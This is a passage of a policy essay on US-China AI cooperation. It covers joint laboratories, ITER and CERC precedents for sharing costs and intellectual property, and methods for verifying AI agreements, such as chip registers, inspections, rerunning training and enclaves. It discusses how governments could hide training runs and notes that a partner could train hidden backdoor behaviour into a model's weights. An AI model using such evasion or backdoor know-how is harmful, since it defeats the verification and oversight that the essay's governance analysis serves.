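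An Intelsat for AGI could start without China's agreement. MacAskill thinks such a project would become much more likely if American leaders came to expect an explosive acceleration in AI. America's allies would need to negotiate as a group, as the Europeans did in the 1960s, and insist on the founder rule. To join, China would need a veto over a few decisions, and guaranteed chip deliveries before it gave up its own frontier training.

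These conditions are in tension. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. He was criticising *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal that has no joint laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime as the plan's linchpin. Under the plan, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, frontier research would be public, and each power could destroy chips its rival had added since the deal. Plan A avoids the problems of merging companies and choosing one set of values, but the two sides would still disagree over what each should give up.

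A CERN-like laboratory would be easiest to set up with China if it did not try to build the best models. It could instead work on safety and publish everything, so it wouldn't need to stay ahead of private companies or protect its weights. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if the more ambitious plans fail. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed a still smaller step, in which the two countries' top companies would test each other's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*).

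Such a laboratory could begin with 500 H100s of its own, which would cost about $16 million at 2025 prices. It would stay below the November limit even if Chinese researchers used all of them. At 40% of full speed, the chips could train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch in about five weeks. Researchers from both countries could then study every stage of its training, which they can't do with an open model that someone else has finished.

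## Dividing costs, ownership and results

Partners in a joint laboratory, even one with only 500 chips, have to agree on who buys the chips and who may use the models and findings the laboratory produces. They can pay in cash or in kind, in equal or unequal shares. They can own the results jointly or separately, and publish them or keep them private. These choices affect one another. A partner that pays a tenth of the cost may be happy to see everything published, while one that pays half will probably want something more in return.

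An in-kind contribution is a partner's share provided as parts, work or data instead of money. Governments like them because the spending supports jobs and skills at home. With cash, though, the project can buy from the best supplier and replace one that is late. In-kind contributions are also harder to value, since a partner may think its data is worth far more than anyone would pay for it.

The contract also has to separate background intellectual property, which a partner owned before the project or develops outside it, from project intellectual property, which the project creates. If a company brings its own training software to a joint project, the software is background property and the resulting model weights are project property. Without rights to the software, the other partner could own half of the model but be unable to retrain it.

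### How ITER divides the work

The fusion reactor ITER is the closest large precedent, because China, the United States, the EU, Japan and Korea are all full members, along with India and Russia. According to ITER's membership page, Europe pays 45.6% of the construction costs and the other six pay about 9.1% each. India pays the same share as the United States, although its economy is much smaller. Europe pays five times as much partly because it hosts the reactor, which brings it jobs and contracts. It also has to provide the land, roads, power supply and an international school.

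About nine tenths of the contributions to ITER are in kind. Each member has a domestic agency that hires manufacturers and delivers finished parts to the site in France. Europe made five of the nine sectors of the reactor's ring-shaped chamber, and Korea made four. Europe delivered its last sector in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Engineers join each sector to two giant magnets from Europe or Japan, wound with superconducting cable from six members, including China, and then lower the module into place. They installed the seventh of the nine modules on 25 and 26 November with less than 5 cm to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

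ITER uses its own unit of account to compare contributions from countries with different prices. One unit was worth about €1,700 in 2014. A member that delivers a part gets a fixed credit for it, whatever the part cost to make. If the credit for a magnet is 10,000 units (€17 million) and the member spends €30 million, it pays the extra €13 million. The fixed credit protects the other members from overruns but hides the project's true total cost. *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015), a set of workshop slides, notes that members don't report their actual costs, which may be several times the credited value.

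ITER's members still value in-kind work. The project's latest plan requires 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with radio waves. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's domestic agency, Fusion for Energy, proposed to deliver up to 16 of them in return for paying less cash, because it wanted to strengthen European industry in that technology.

### What each ITER member may use

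An annex to the ITER members' treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), sets out who owns what. The treaty is published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

| Intellectual property | Owner | What the other members get |
|---|---|---|
| Created by a member or its contractor during ITER work | Generally whoever created it | A free licence for publicly funded fusion research, and a licence for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as any outsider's |
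| Created by ITER's own staff | The ITER organisation | The same |
| Background patents that a part depends on | The existing owner | A free licence for publicly funded fusion research; for commercial fusion, the owner must try to license the patent or supply the part |
| Background trade secrets that a part depends on | The existing owner | A chance to buy a licence or the finished part; only the ITER organisation can use the secrets free, to build, run and repair the reactor |

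Co-ownership is the exception and applies only when several parties create something together and nobody can separate their contributions. The co-owners then have to agree on how to use it. Members may use what they receive only for peaceful purposes.

Each domestic agency has to pass these duties on to its suppliers. For instance, a model contract from Fusion for Energy requires a contractor to license its background to ITER's members on request. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a central database in which agencies and contractors declare both kinds of property. Specialists from every member meet once a year to review it. An AI project could copy this system cheaply, and it should register each partner's background before work starts, when nobody knows which piece will be valuable.

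The American project office, US ITER, advertises in *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science* that the United States gets access to all the results for about 9% of the cost. Every other member gets the same access, including Europe, which pays much more.

### How far in-kind work explains the delays and costs

ITER's planned start has slipped from 2016 to 2019, 2020, 2025 and then 2034, according to Physics World's timeline, though the machine that starts in 2034 should be more complete than the one in earlier plans. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel needed for large amounts of fusion power, should follow in 2039, according to IFPiLM, a Polish plasma research institute.

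In 2010 the whole project was estimated to cost around €15 billion. At the end of 2024 Fusion for Energy put the cost of Europe's obligations alone at €25.8 billion, up from €21.6 billion a year earlier in the same prices. Dividing €25.8 billion by Europe's 45.6% share gives a total of about €57 billion, but this figure isn't reliable, because the same part can cost much less to make in another country.

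In-kind work probably explains much of this. ITER's director-general is responsible for the quality of the parts, but the domestic agencies hold most of the contracts with the manufacturers. The director-general also can't reassign a late part to another country without the consent of the members concerned. Assembly depends on in-kind contributions, which ITER's 2021 annual report called its "key driver", so a delay in one country can hold up the installation of finished parts from the others.

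But there were other causes. The members divided the work in 2006 but didn't finalise the detailed design until 2010. An independent review in 2014 found the project in "a malaise" and recommended overhauling its management. TechSpot reports that the 2024 delay was mainly due to the pandemic and repairs to important components. Engineers had found that the edges of some chamber sectors were the wrong shape for welding and that cooling pipes had cracked, mistakes that a supplier paid in cash could also have made.

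ITER also changed its design, for example by replacing beryllium with tungsten on the reactor's inner wall. The Court of Auditors attributes most of the latest rise in Europe's costs to the new plan. Fusion for Energy estimated that inflation caused by the pandemic and the war in Ukraine added €246 million in 2008 prices, a small part of the increase.

Projects with a single owner can go wrong too. The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laser that the United States built for itself, opened years late and cost several times its original budget. ITER has recently been doing better while keeping in-kind work. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that its engineers installed the sixth module almost six months early, though this was against the more generous schedule from 2024. No published figure separates the effect of in-kind work from that of other causes. In-kind work seems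 to have made ordinary engineering problems slower and more expensive to fix, but it may also have been necessary to get seven members to join.

The delay has created a legal problem as well. The ITER treaty runs until 2042 and the members can extend it only to 2052, but the new plan runs until 2059, so they would have to amend the treaty to finish the work. ITER's council had not formally approved the plan when the Court of Auditors reported in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the council confirmed in mid-2026 that the project was working under the new plan.

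### What carries over to AI

ITER's members can share every result fairly safely because a country that knows how to build a fusion reactor still needs factories, skilled workers and many billions of euros to build one. In AI, whoever has a copy of the weights already has the product, so an AI project that copied ITER's rule of full access would give away much more.

ITER's limits on use are also hard to copy. A licence for fusion research has a reasonably clear boundary, because a magnet built for a particular fusion reactor has few other uses. An organisation could switch a general-purpose language model from medical research to weapons research without outsiders noticing. Limits on use make more sense for narrow models, such as one that predicts rainfall.

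An AI project may also depend less on each partner's contribution than ITER does. ITER's reactor chamber is useless with only eight of its nine sectors, so every member can hold up the project and would be hard to replace. *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Russia still had a role in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, and this dependence may help to explain why. An AI model trained without one partner's data may be only slightly worse. One late partner is therefore less likely to stall an AI project, but each partner also has less protection against the others continuing without it.

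For AI, partners could sensibly pay cash for standard items such as chips and accept in-kind contributions where one partner has something the others can't easily buy. For example, a Chinese university might write and mark the Chinese half of a safety test. Partners who promise computing power should specify the number of operations and the delivery date, because 100 chips delivered three years late will be worth much less than the others expected.

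ITER's treaty doesn't require any member to break its own export control laws. An AI agreement will almost certainly need the same exception, so it should also specify what happens if a government refuses a licence. It could fairly require a partner that can't deliver its chips or software to pay the agreed value in cash.

### The US-China Clean Energy Research Center

The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC) was much smaller than ITER and was funded differently. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the $150 million centre in November 2009, according to CERC. Each government paid its own country's researchers, and the two groups worked together on cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. Because there was no shared budget, the governments had no contributions to argue over and didn't have to trust each other with their money.

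Participants in each of the three fields had to agree on a Technology Management Plan before work could begin. Under these plans, partners kept their background intellectual property and promised to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences to whatever a joint project produced, so that the owner could license the same invention to several companies. CERC-BEE's *Intellectual Property* explains that both governments endorsed the plans in 2011, which was meant to make them legally enforceable.

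The best evidence on results comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016) found that the US Department of Energy had committed $47.5 million to CERC by September 2015, and that private partners roughly doubled the American spending. By the end of that year, CERC had supported about 1,124 researchers from both countries and produced 26 patent applications and 15 products, including a sealant that reduces energy use in buildings.

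GAO couldn't judge whether this was a good return, because CERC had set no targets for its main measures. Officials replied that nobody can predict what research will achieve. That is true of discoveries, but an AI project could still set targets for what it controls, such as how many tests both sides will run by a certain date.

Eight of the 12 organisations that GAO asked found the plans helpful. In one case, a Chinese company wanted an exclusive licence to an American partner's technology, and the plan helped the partner keep the right to license it to others in China.

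But American participants shared background property with Chinese organisations in only three of more than 80 projects. Several companies told GAO they avoided sharing with any possible competitor, and three of them also doubted Chinese courts would protect them. Two companies in the vehicle programme said they wouldn't share such property in any joint research. The companies were probably right to be careful, but their caution meant the partners rarely combined their best technology.

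The partners were more willing to share information that was expensive to produce but revealed little. Some partners in the vehicle programme agreed to exchange battery test data, which saved months of testing. The coal researchers used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that the capture could cost significantly less than they had first estimated. AI developers may be similarly willing to share test results, because they can do so while keeping their training methods secret.

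CERC-BEE's *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017) announced CERC's first joint US-China agreement on intellectual property, about six years after work began. The agreement covered an open-source tool for checking how efficiently buildings use energy. The partners may have found joint ownership easiest to accept for a product they planned to give away.

Opinions of CERC as a whole differ. Officials in both governments praised it, and American officials told GAO that it had built trust that helped produce the two presidents' 2014 climate announcement. *Gains from Collaborative R&D*, a study of American and Chinese inventors, found in its preliminary results that CERC had been less productive than expected and that differences between the two countries' intellectual property systems were one of the largest barriers. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American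 companies thought CERC had helped Chinese competitors, especially in electric vehicles. So little was shared through CERC that American companies' background technology is unlikely to explain much of China's lead in electric vehicles, although the companies could still have lost out on what the projects created.

### Who owns an improvement

Part of the problem was that two sets of rules conflicted, as Mark Cohen, an American specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, explains on his blog, China IPR. Under the US-China science agreement, partners were supposed to share the rights to what they created together. Under China's rules on importing technology, an improvement belonged to whoever made it, so a Chinese institute that improved battery software licensed from an American laboratory owned the improvement. The foreign supplier was also liable if the technology infringed somebody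 else's rights.

Cohen describes the rules as giving the Chinese side everything developed in China. The clause he quotes is narrower, since an American who made an improvement would have owned it. But in most licences to a Chinese partner, the partner would make the improvements. The import rules also had higher legal status than the science agreement, because they came from the State council, China's cabinet, while a single ministry had negotiated the agreement.

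In March 2018 the United States challenged the rules at the WTO. Later that year, in June according to the Congressional Research Service or September according to Cohen, the two governments added new ownership terms to the science agreement. These terms avoided the conflict without settling it, by encouraging partners to negotiate ownership themselves and allowing a researcher's rights to depend on whether he or she was a visitor or an employee. In March 2019 China removed the two disputed provisions from its import rules, so partners can now agree on a different division.

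The December 2024 text of the science agreement covers only cooperation between governments, so companies and other private participants have no protection under it. In 2017, American officials had identified more than 400 Chinese patents that were linked to projects under the agreement and had brought the United States no commercial benefit. The 2024 text still doesn't require the two sides to tell each other about patents that result from joint work. Cohen also points to a Chinese rule from 1986 that in some circumstances requires Chinese scholars abroad to disclose possible patents to their embassy.

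Cohen's most technical concern is a translation. The English text makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations". The Chinese text uses a word for a lower kind of rule, which Cohen fears could let officials bring back the old ownership terms without going through the State Council. He doesn't report that anyone has tried this.

An AI project needs its own contract because the 2024 text excludes AI development. The contract should state who owns improvements and which language version prevails, and it should require each partner to notify the other before applying for a patent.

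### A jointly trained model under three contracts

Suppose a Korean company and a Chinese company want to train a model that predicts how batteries age and when they might catch fire. Both have years of test records. Training costs €12 million, and they expect the model to earn €4 million a year for five years. Only the Korean company can easily rent enough advanced chips to train another version.

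They consider three contracts:

- One owner. The Korean company pays for the training and owns the model. It also pays the Chinese company €4 million at the start for the use of its records, and gives it a permanent licence to run the model in its own factories.
- Joint ownership. The companies split the training bill and the income equally, and neither may license or sell the model without the other's consent.
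- Open release. They split the training bill and let anyone download the model. They hope to benefit from safer batteries and earn nothing from the model directly.

| | One owner | Joint ownership | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Korean company | Both, each with a copy | Anyone may use them under an open licence |
| Training data | Each keeps its own; the Korean company may use the Chinese records for this model only | Each keeps its own and licenses it for joint training | Each keeps its own; nobody publishes it |
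| Later fine-tuned versions | Korean company, unless the licence lets the Chinese company adapt its copy | Whoever makes one, but selling it needs the other's consent | Whoever makes one |
| Safety findings | Shared with both; the owner can't block publication | Shared with both; neither can block publication | Published |

The partners should always put the details of ownership in writing. Courts in most countries haven't decided whether copyright protects model weights, so ownership depends heavily on the contract and on keeping the weights secret. The rules for joint ownership also differ between countries. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent can license it without asking or paying the other, unless they have agreed otherwise. In China, a co-owner can also grant ordinary licences alone but has to share the fees.

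All three contracts should require the partners to disclose safety findings. If the model misses a type of battery fire, both companies and their customers need to know, and the warning reveals very little about how to build a better model. The partners could allow a short delay before disclosure to fix the fault. ITER has a similar exception, which lets its organisation use even a supplier's trade secrets when a regulator requires them for safety.

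If everything goes to plan, sole and joint ownership are equally profitable. The model earns €20 million, which leaves €8 million after training costs, or €4 million for each company. Joint ownership seems fairer because both companies have a say.

But this arrangement fails if the Korean company can train a successor alone, because a successor has different weights and the consent rule for the original model doesn't cover it. If the successor would take all the original's customers, the Korean company earns more by going alone as long as training costs less than half of the remaining income, the share it would otherwise give up.

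At signing, going alone isn't worthwhile, because training costs €12 million and half of the income is only €10 million. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues used, a successor costs €4 million a year later, while half of the remaining income is €8 million. If the Korean company then went alone, it would make a total profit of €8 million, and the Chinese company would lose €4 million. The next table continues the calculation, assuming that compute is the only cost and that chip prices stay the same.

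| Years since signing | Cost of a successor | Half of the remaining income | Royalty that removes the gain from going alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €12 million | €10 million | None needed |
| 1 | €4 million | €8 million | 25% |
| 2 | €1.3 million | €6 million | 39% |
| 3 | €0.4 million | €4 million | 44% |

The one-owner contract still works if only the Chinese company's partner can train a successor, because the Chinese company already has its €4 million and can keep running the model. The contract would be weaker if the Chinese company could train the successor instead, because it could take the payment and then compete, perhaps by training on the model's answers. Open release works whichever company trains the successor, since neither was counting on controlling the model. The other company can still build on the original, though it has no right to the successor.

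Companies that still want joint ownership could agree on a royalty for any successor model that uses the joint weights, the other side's records or the joint model's answers. In the example, the royalty would need to rise towards 50% as training became cheaper. It would protect the Chinese company only if that company could show that the successor came from the joint model. Alternatively, each partner could have the right to pay half the cost of the other's successor in return for a copy and half the income. Each company could also keep its most useful records on its own computers, so that neither could train a good successor without the other. This would protect the Chinese company only while its records remained hard to replace.

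## Checking compliance while protecting secrets

A partner can collect royalties on a successor model only if it knows the successor exists. This problem is far more serious between governments. A country could send scientists to a joint laboratory, take home its methods and a copy of the shared model, and use them to build a better model in secret. Even a government with no such plan might start a secret project as insurance if it suspected the other side of having one.

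The obvious remedy is to let each side look inside the other's data centres, but these hold exactly what rivals most want to hide from each other. The partners would have to check four things without exposing much else:

1. Undeclared data centres. Does a partner have large numbers of AI chips at a site it hasn't reported?
2. Undeclared training runs. Is a known data centre training a model that its owner hasn't reported?
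3. The content of declared runs. Did a reported run use the data, methods and compute that the partner said it did?
4. Use of the shared model. Has a partner retrained its copy, or used it for something the agreement forbids?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that governments could eventually have six largely independent kinds of check, so that a cheater who got past one would still face the others. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and ordinary spying. Governments could start these fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. The other three rely on technology, and a determined government could probably get round them until researchers have done much more work.

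| Method | Most useful for finding | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and supply records | Undeclared data centres | Partial estimates by private researchers; no shared register |
| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Satellites in use; power records need the other government's help |
| Inspection | Missing or extra chips at known sites | Technically possible now, but no agreement provides for it |
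| Recomputing part of a training run | False reports about declared runs | Research prototypes |
| Devices in or beside chips | Undeclared runs at known sites | Some security features exist; most devices are proposals |

None of these checks can show what a partner does with a copy of the shared model on computers that nobody monitors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping the weights in a well-guarded data centre and monitoring it closely. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would give each country its own version of the model, so this check would work only if both versions stayed in monitored buildings.

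### Chip counts and supply records

Chips are easier to track than data centres because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and track it to its data centre. China would have to open its chip factories to inspectors too.

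Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. If those were all H100s in one project, running at 40% of full speed, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, well above the limit MacAskill's plan would put on outside training. The chips are probably spread among many owners, but the records can't prove it.

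Each government would also learn from a complete register how much compute the other has and where it is, which would help it choose targets in a war. Partners could reduce this danger by registering each site's region and number of chips, and giving the exact address only to inspectors shortly before a visit. Smuggling and false sales records could still make the register unreliable.

### Satellite images and power data

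A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building its size. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Four is a very small number, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten explain that smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

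Electricity records can help inspectors find large data centres, but not small ones. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one, but millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s. A government could also hide a large data centre by generating its own power or disguising the site as a factory, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. The records can also reveal military secrets, such as how busy a weapons factory is.

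Hiding a large training run under the sea would be less practical than it sounds. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers such a run on 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in line with the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour, and the chips would be in sealed containers on the seabed. Construction would also be conspicuous, because it takes large shipyards and specialised cable-laying ships. Teague and colleagues consider an underground or disguised site on land more likely.

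### Inspection

Inspectors could count chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart stress that this needs no new technology, and that physical access can often make up for tools that don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues would begin their proposed halt by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips. But inspectors would also see the layout, cooling, suppliers' names and security arrangements. The host could move equipment before a visit or keep some rooms closed, and a correct count doesn't show what the chips are doing.

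Restricting the connections between chips can limit what they are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group can still serve users, because a 1,000-word answer takes up only a few kilobytes. Ordinary training across groups would be much slower, because the groups exchange updates about as large as the model itself at every step, or roughly 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code.

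However, researchers are getting better at training over slow links, and a single isolated group of 128 H100s could perform about 4.4 × 10²³ operations in 100 days. That is more than four times the 10²³ limit that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would set for further training of an existing model.

#### How many sites to visit

Suppose the partners have declared 200 sites and inspectors visit 20 at random. If 10 sites are breaking the rules, the inspectors have about a 66% chance of visiting at least one of them. If only one site is breaking the rules, they have a 10% chance of visiting it.

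| Sites breaking the rules | 20 visits | 40 visits | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 200 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 of 200 | 66% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 20 of 200 | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

Random visits are good at exposing widespread cheating, but they can miss a secret project confined to one site. Repeating the visits reduces that risk. If inspectors draw a new random sample of 20 from 200 sites every month, they have a 72% chance of visiting a particular site within a year.

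These figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognise only half, their chance of detecting a violation in the ten-site case falls from 66% to about 40%. Inspectors who visit only listed sites will also miss any unlisted ones, so inspections have to be combined with chip records and a right to visit suspicious undeclared sites.

### Recomputing part of a training run

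A developer can save a model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the code and data used in each interval. Before the partner chooses which intervals to check, the developer hands over a digital fingerprint of every saved file, so the partner can detect any later changes. The partner then repeats the training for a few intervals and compares the results with the saved weights.

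If the developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and the partner repeats 30, the check uses 3% of the original compute. It has about a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsified a tenth of the stretches, but only a 3% chance of catching one who falsified a single stretch.

The results may also differ when nobody has cheated. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits, and these small differences grow over many steps. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, notes that exact repetition is difficult on systems optimised for speed. Forcing the chips to give identical results can slow them down. Mathematical proofs of correct training avoid the need to repeat it, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models. If the partners accept small differences instead, a cheater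 can try to keep its changes small enough to pass.

Rerunning part of a training run to check it exposes the weights, code and data, so it has to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that reruns only small blocks of a model at a time, inside a protected part of a processor. The system was designed for customers who pay a company to adapt a model, and a government would be much more capable of cheating than most companies.

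The partners can also compare the total declared work with what the data centre could have done, but a small gap in the records of a very large data centre can matter more than all the work done at a small one. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If the records account for 95% of that, the missing 5% is about 5 × 10²³ operations, again enough for a lot of further training on a shared model.

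### Devices in or beside chips

A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delays can make the chip seem further away but never closer. The method depends on a secret key that identifies the chip, and if someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

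Other built-in features could record what a chip does, but neither government is likely to trust chips that the other's companies designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which the company denied. This distrust is a good reason to put the monitor beside the chip, in a separate device that both sides have examined.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such design, in which a second processor monitors the AI chip from inside a sealed case. It would count operations, record fingerprints of the training data, and erase its secrets if anyone opened the case. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the traffic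 into and out of a group of chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to work out whether the recordings matched the declared work.

A device that monitors this traffic may also have access to the model and its training data, so partners would have to control it as carefully as the chips. The device also provides no information about data centres where it isn't installed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a partial solution: matching every published model to a verified training run. A model with no matching run would be evidence of secret training, but this check would miss secret military projects because they wouldn't publish their models.

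### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar conflict between checking and secrecy in the 1980s. In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed a treaty banning underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. More than a decade later, the United States had not ratified it because American officials doubted they could tell from abroad whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit. They relied on distant seismometers, and the same explosion shakes the ground more strongly in some rocks than in others. Evernden and Marsh, in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, blamed misjudged yields for incorrect claims that the Soviet Union was cheating.

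The Reagan administration wanted to measure the power of explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole a few yards from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. Instruments recorded how quickly the cable shortened, which showed how powerful the explosion was. Moscow preferred seismic measurements and had objected that equipment so close to a bomb could help the Americans spy on it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons.

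Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories had met in Geneva that year to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Delegations visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and the governments signed a detailed agreement in Moscow that May. The United States set off an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union set one off at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both sides measured both explosions on site. In a statement on the day of the first test, Reagan said he hoped the results would help Moscow to accept CORRTEX as a routine check (Reagan Library, 1988).

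The equipment had to measure the explosion without recording anything about the bomb. An index of the experiment's papers at the National Archives lists designs from July 1988 for an "anti-intrusiveness device". The governments later wrote detailed rules for such equipment into a protocol to the 1974 treaty, known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty:

- The visitors brought two identical sets of their main recording equipment. The host chose one for the test and could spend up to 30 days examining the other.
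- The host supplied a device for each cable, from models both sides had approved, that blocked any signal unrelated to the measurement.
- Both sides sealed the recording cabins whenever the visitors were away.
- The host's staff normally took the photographs, at the visitors' request and while they watched.
- The visitors made two copies of the data, and the host chose which one to keep.

The visitors couldn't safely hide a spying device in either of the two identical sets because they didn't know which one the host would take apart. The host couldn't tamper with the set in use without breaking a seal.

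Distant measurements were also fairly accurate. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) puts the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, based on seismic records. Other seismologists got 118 kilotons using instruments within 750 kilometres of the site. The final protocol provided for both methods, along with inspections of the test site.

The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits this to the experiment's success. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never used the protocol to measure one. The experiment may have mattered more for the relationships it began. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought its main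 result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists".

Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a precedent for cooperation between rivals, and an AI version would suit the joint work on verification tools that they rate as fairly low-risk. Each country could train a small open model on an announced date while both sides measured the compute with their own meters. The host would then publish the true figures so the partners could see whose meter came closest. This would test the instruments but not the search for secret projects, because a secret training run produces little more than heat, whereas seismometers in other countries can pick up even an unannounced nuclear explosion.

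### Limiting a check by design

The Open Skies Treaty limited the optical cameras on observation aircraft to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to make sure it was unarmed and carried only the agreed sensors. It could also supply the aircraft. Because the cameras couldn't record secrets in enough detail, the observed country didn't have to trust the visitors to avoid recording them.

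Partners could also limit how much detail a data centre's power meter records. During training, power use often rises and falls with every step, as the chips calculate and then wait for one another. A thousand readings a second could therefore reveal how long each step lasted and perhaps how efficiently the developer had arranged the work. Storing only an hourly average would conceal these details but still show that the chips had been busy. It would also make a short undeclared job easier to hide, so partners have to decide how small a violation they need to catch before they choose a meter.

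They could also borrow the idea of identical sets. If the visiting side delivered 100 identical meters, the host could take apart ten chosen at random and install the rest. This works best for simple devices. An engineer can cut open a cable and see what is inside, but a modern chip has billions of parts, and finding one malicious circuit among them is an unsolved research problem.

### Keeping secrets inside a joint project

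Partners also have to protect secrets from the colleagues they work with every day, most simply by using separate work areas. People who write safety tests don't need to see how engineers connect the chips, and each side can keep its military specialists and their records out of the building. The nuclear protocol had a similar rule: the host's staff could usually enter the visitors' cabins only if the visitors' team leader agreed. Separation suits a testing project well, but too much of it would defeat the purpose of a laboratory like Goldstein and Salib's, which is meant to pool ideas.

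Shared software needs a different safeguard to protect against backdoors. Both sides should be able to read all the code. Each should also build the program from that code on its own computers and compare its fingerprint with that of the program in use, to confirm that both come from the same code. Careful reviewers still miss flaws. They also can't read a model's weights as they would read code, so a partner could train a hidden behaviour into the model without leaving any suspicious code.

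MacAskill's design divides the keys to an encrypted file of the weights between the partners, but they could go further and split the model itself. If a model has 60 layers, each side could run 30 of them on its own computers and pass the intermediate results to the other. Neither side would hold the whole model, and either could stop it from running. But the two sites would have to exchange data many times to produce each answer, which would make the model much slower. A partner could also save the intermediate results and use them to train a replacement for the other side's half.

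Joint tests on closed models raise the problem from both directions, because the developer wants to hide the model and the tester wants to hide the questions. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code, could solve this in five steps:

1. Both sides read and approve the testing program.
2. The developer loads the encrypted model and the tester loads the encrypted questions.
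3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and calculates a fingerprint of the model.
4. It releases only the score and the fingerprint, then erases everything else.
5. The tester later checks that the model the developer offers to users has the same fingerprint.

The last step prevents a developer from submitting a safer model than the one it uses. It requires ongoing checks on the developer's servers, since changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The partners should also limit the number of tests, because a developer that could submit many slightly different models would learn something about the questions from the scores.

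Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's chips already offer a form of secure enclave, but it may not withstand an attack by a well-funded government. Until something better exists, the partners could run the test on a computer bought together, in a guarded room with no outside connection, and destroy its storage afterwards. This would be slow and fairly expensive, but each side could see for itself what the other was doing.

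### Why falling training costs make hiding easier

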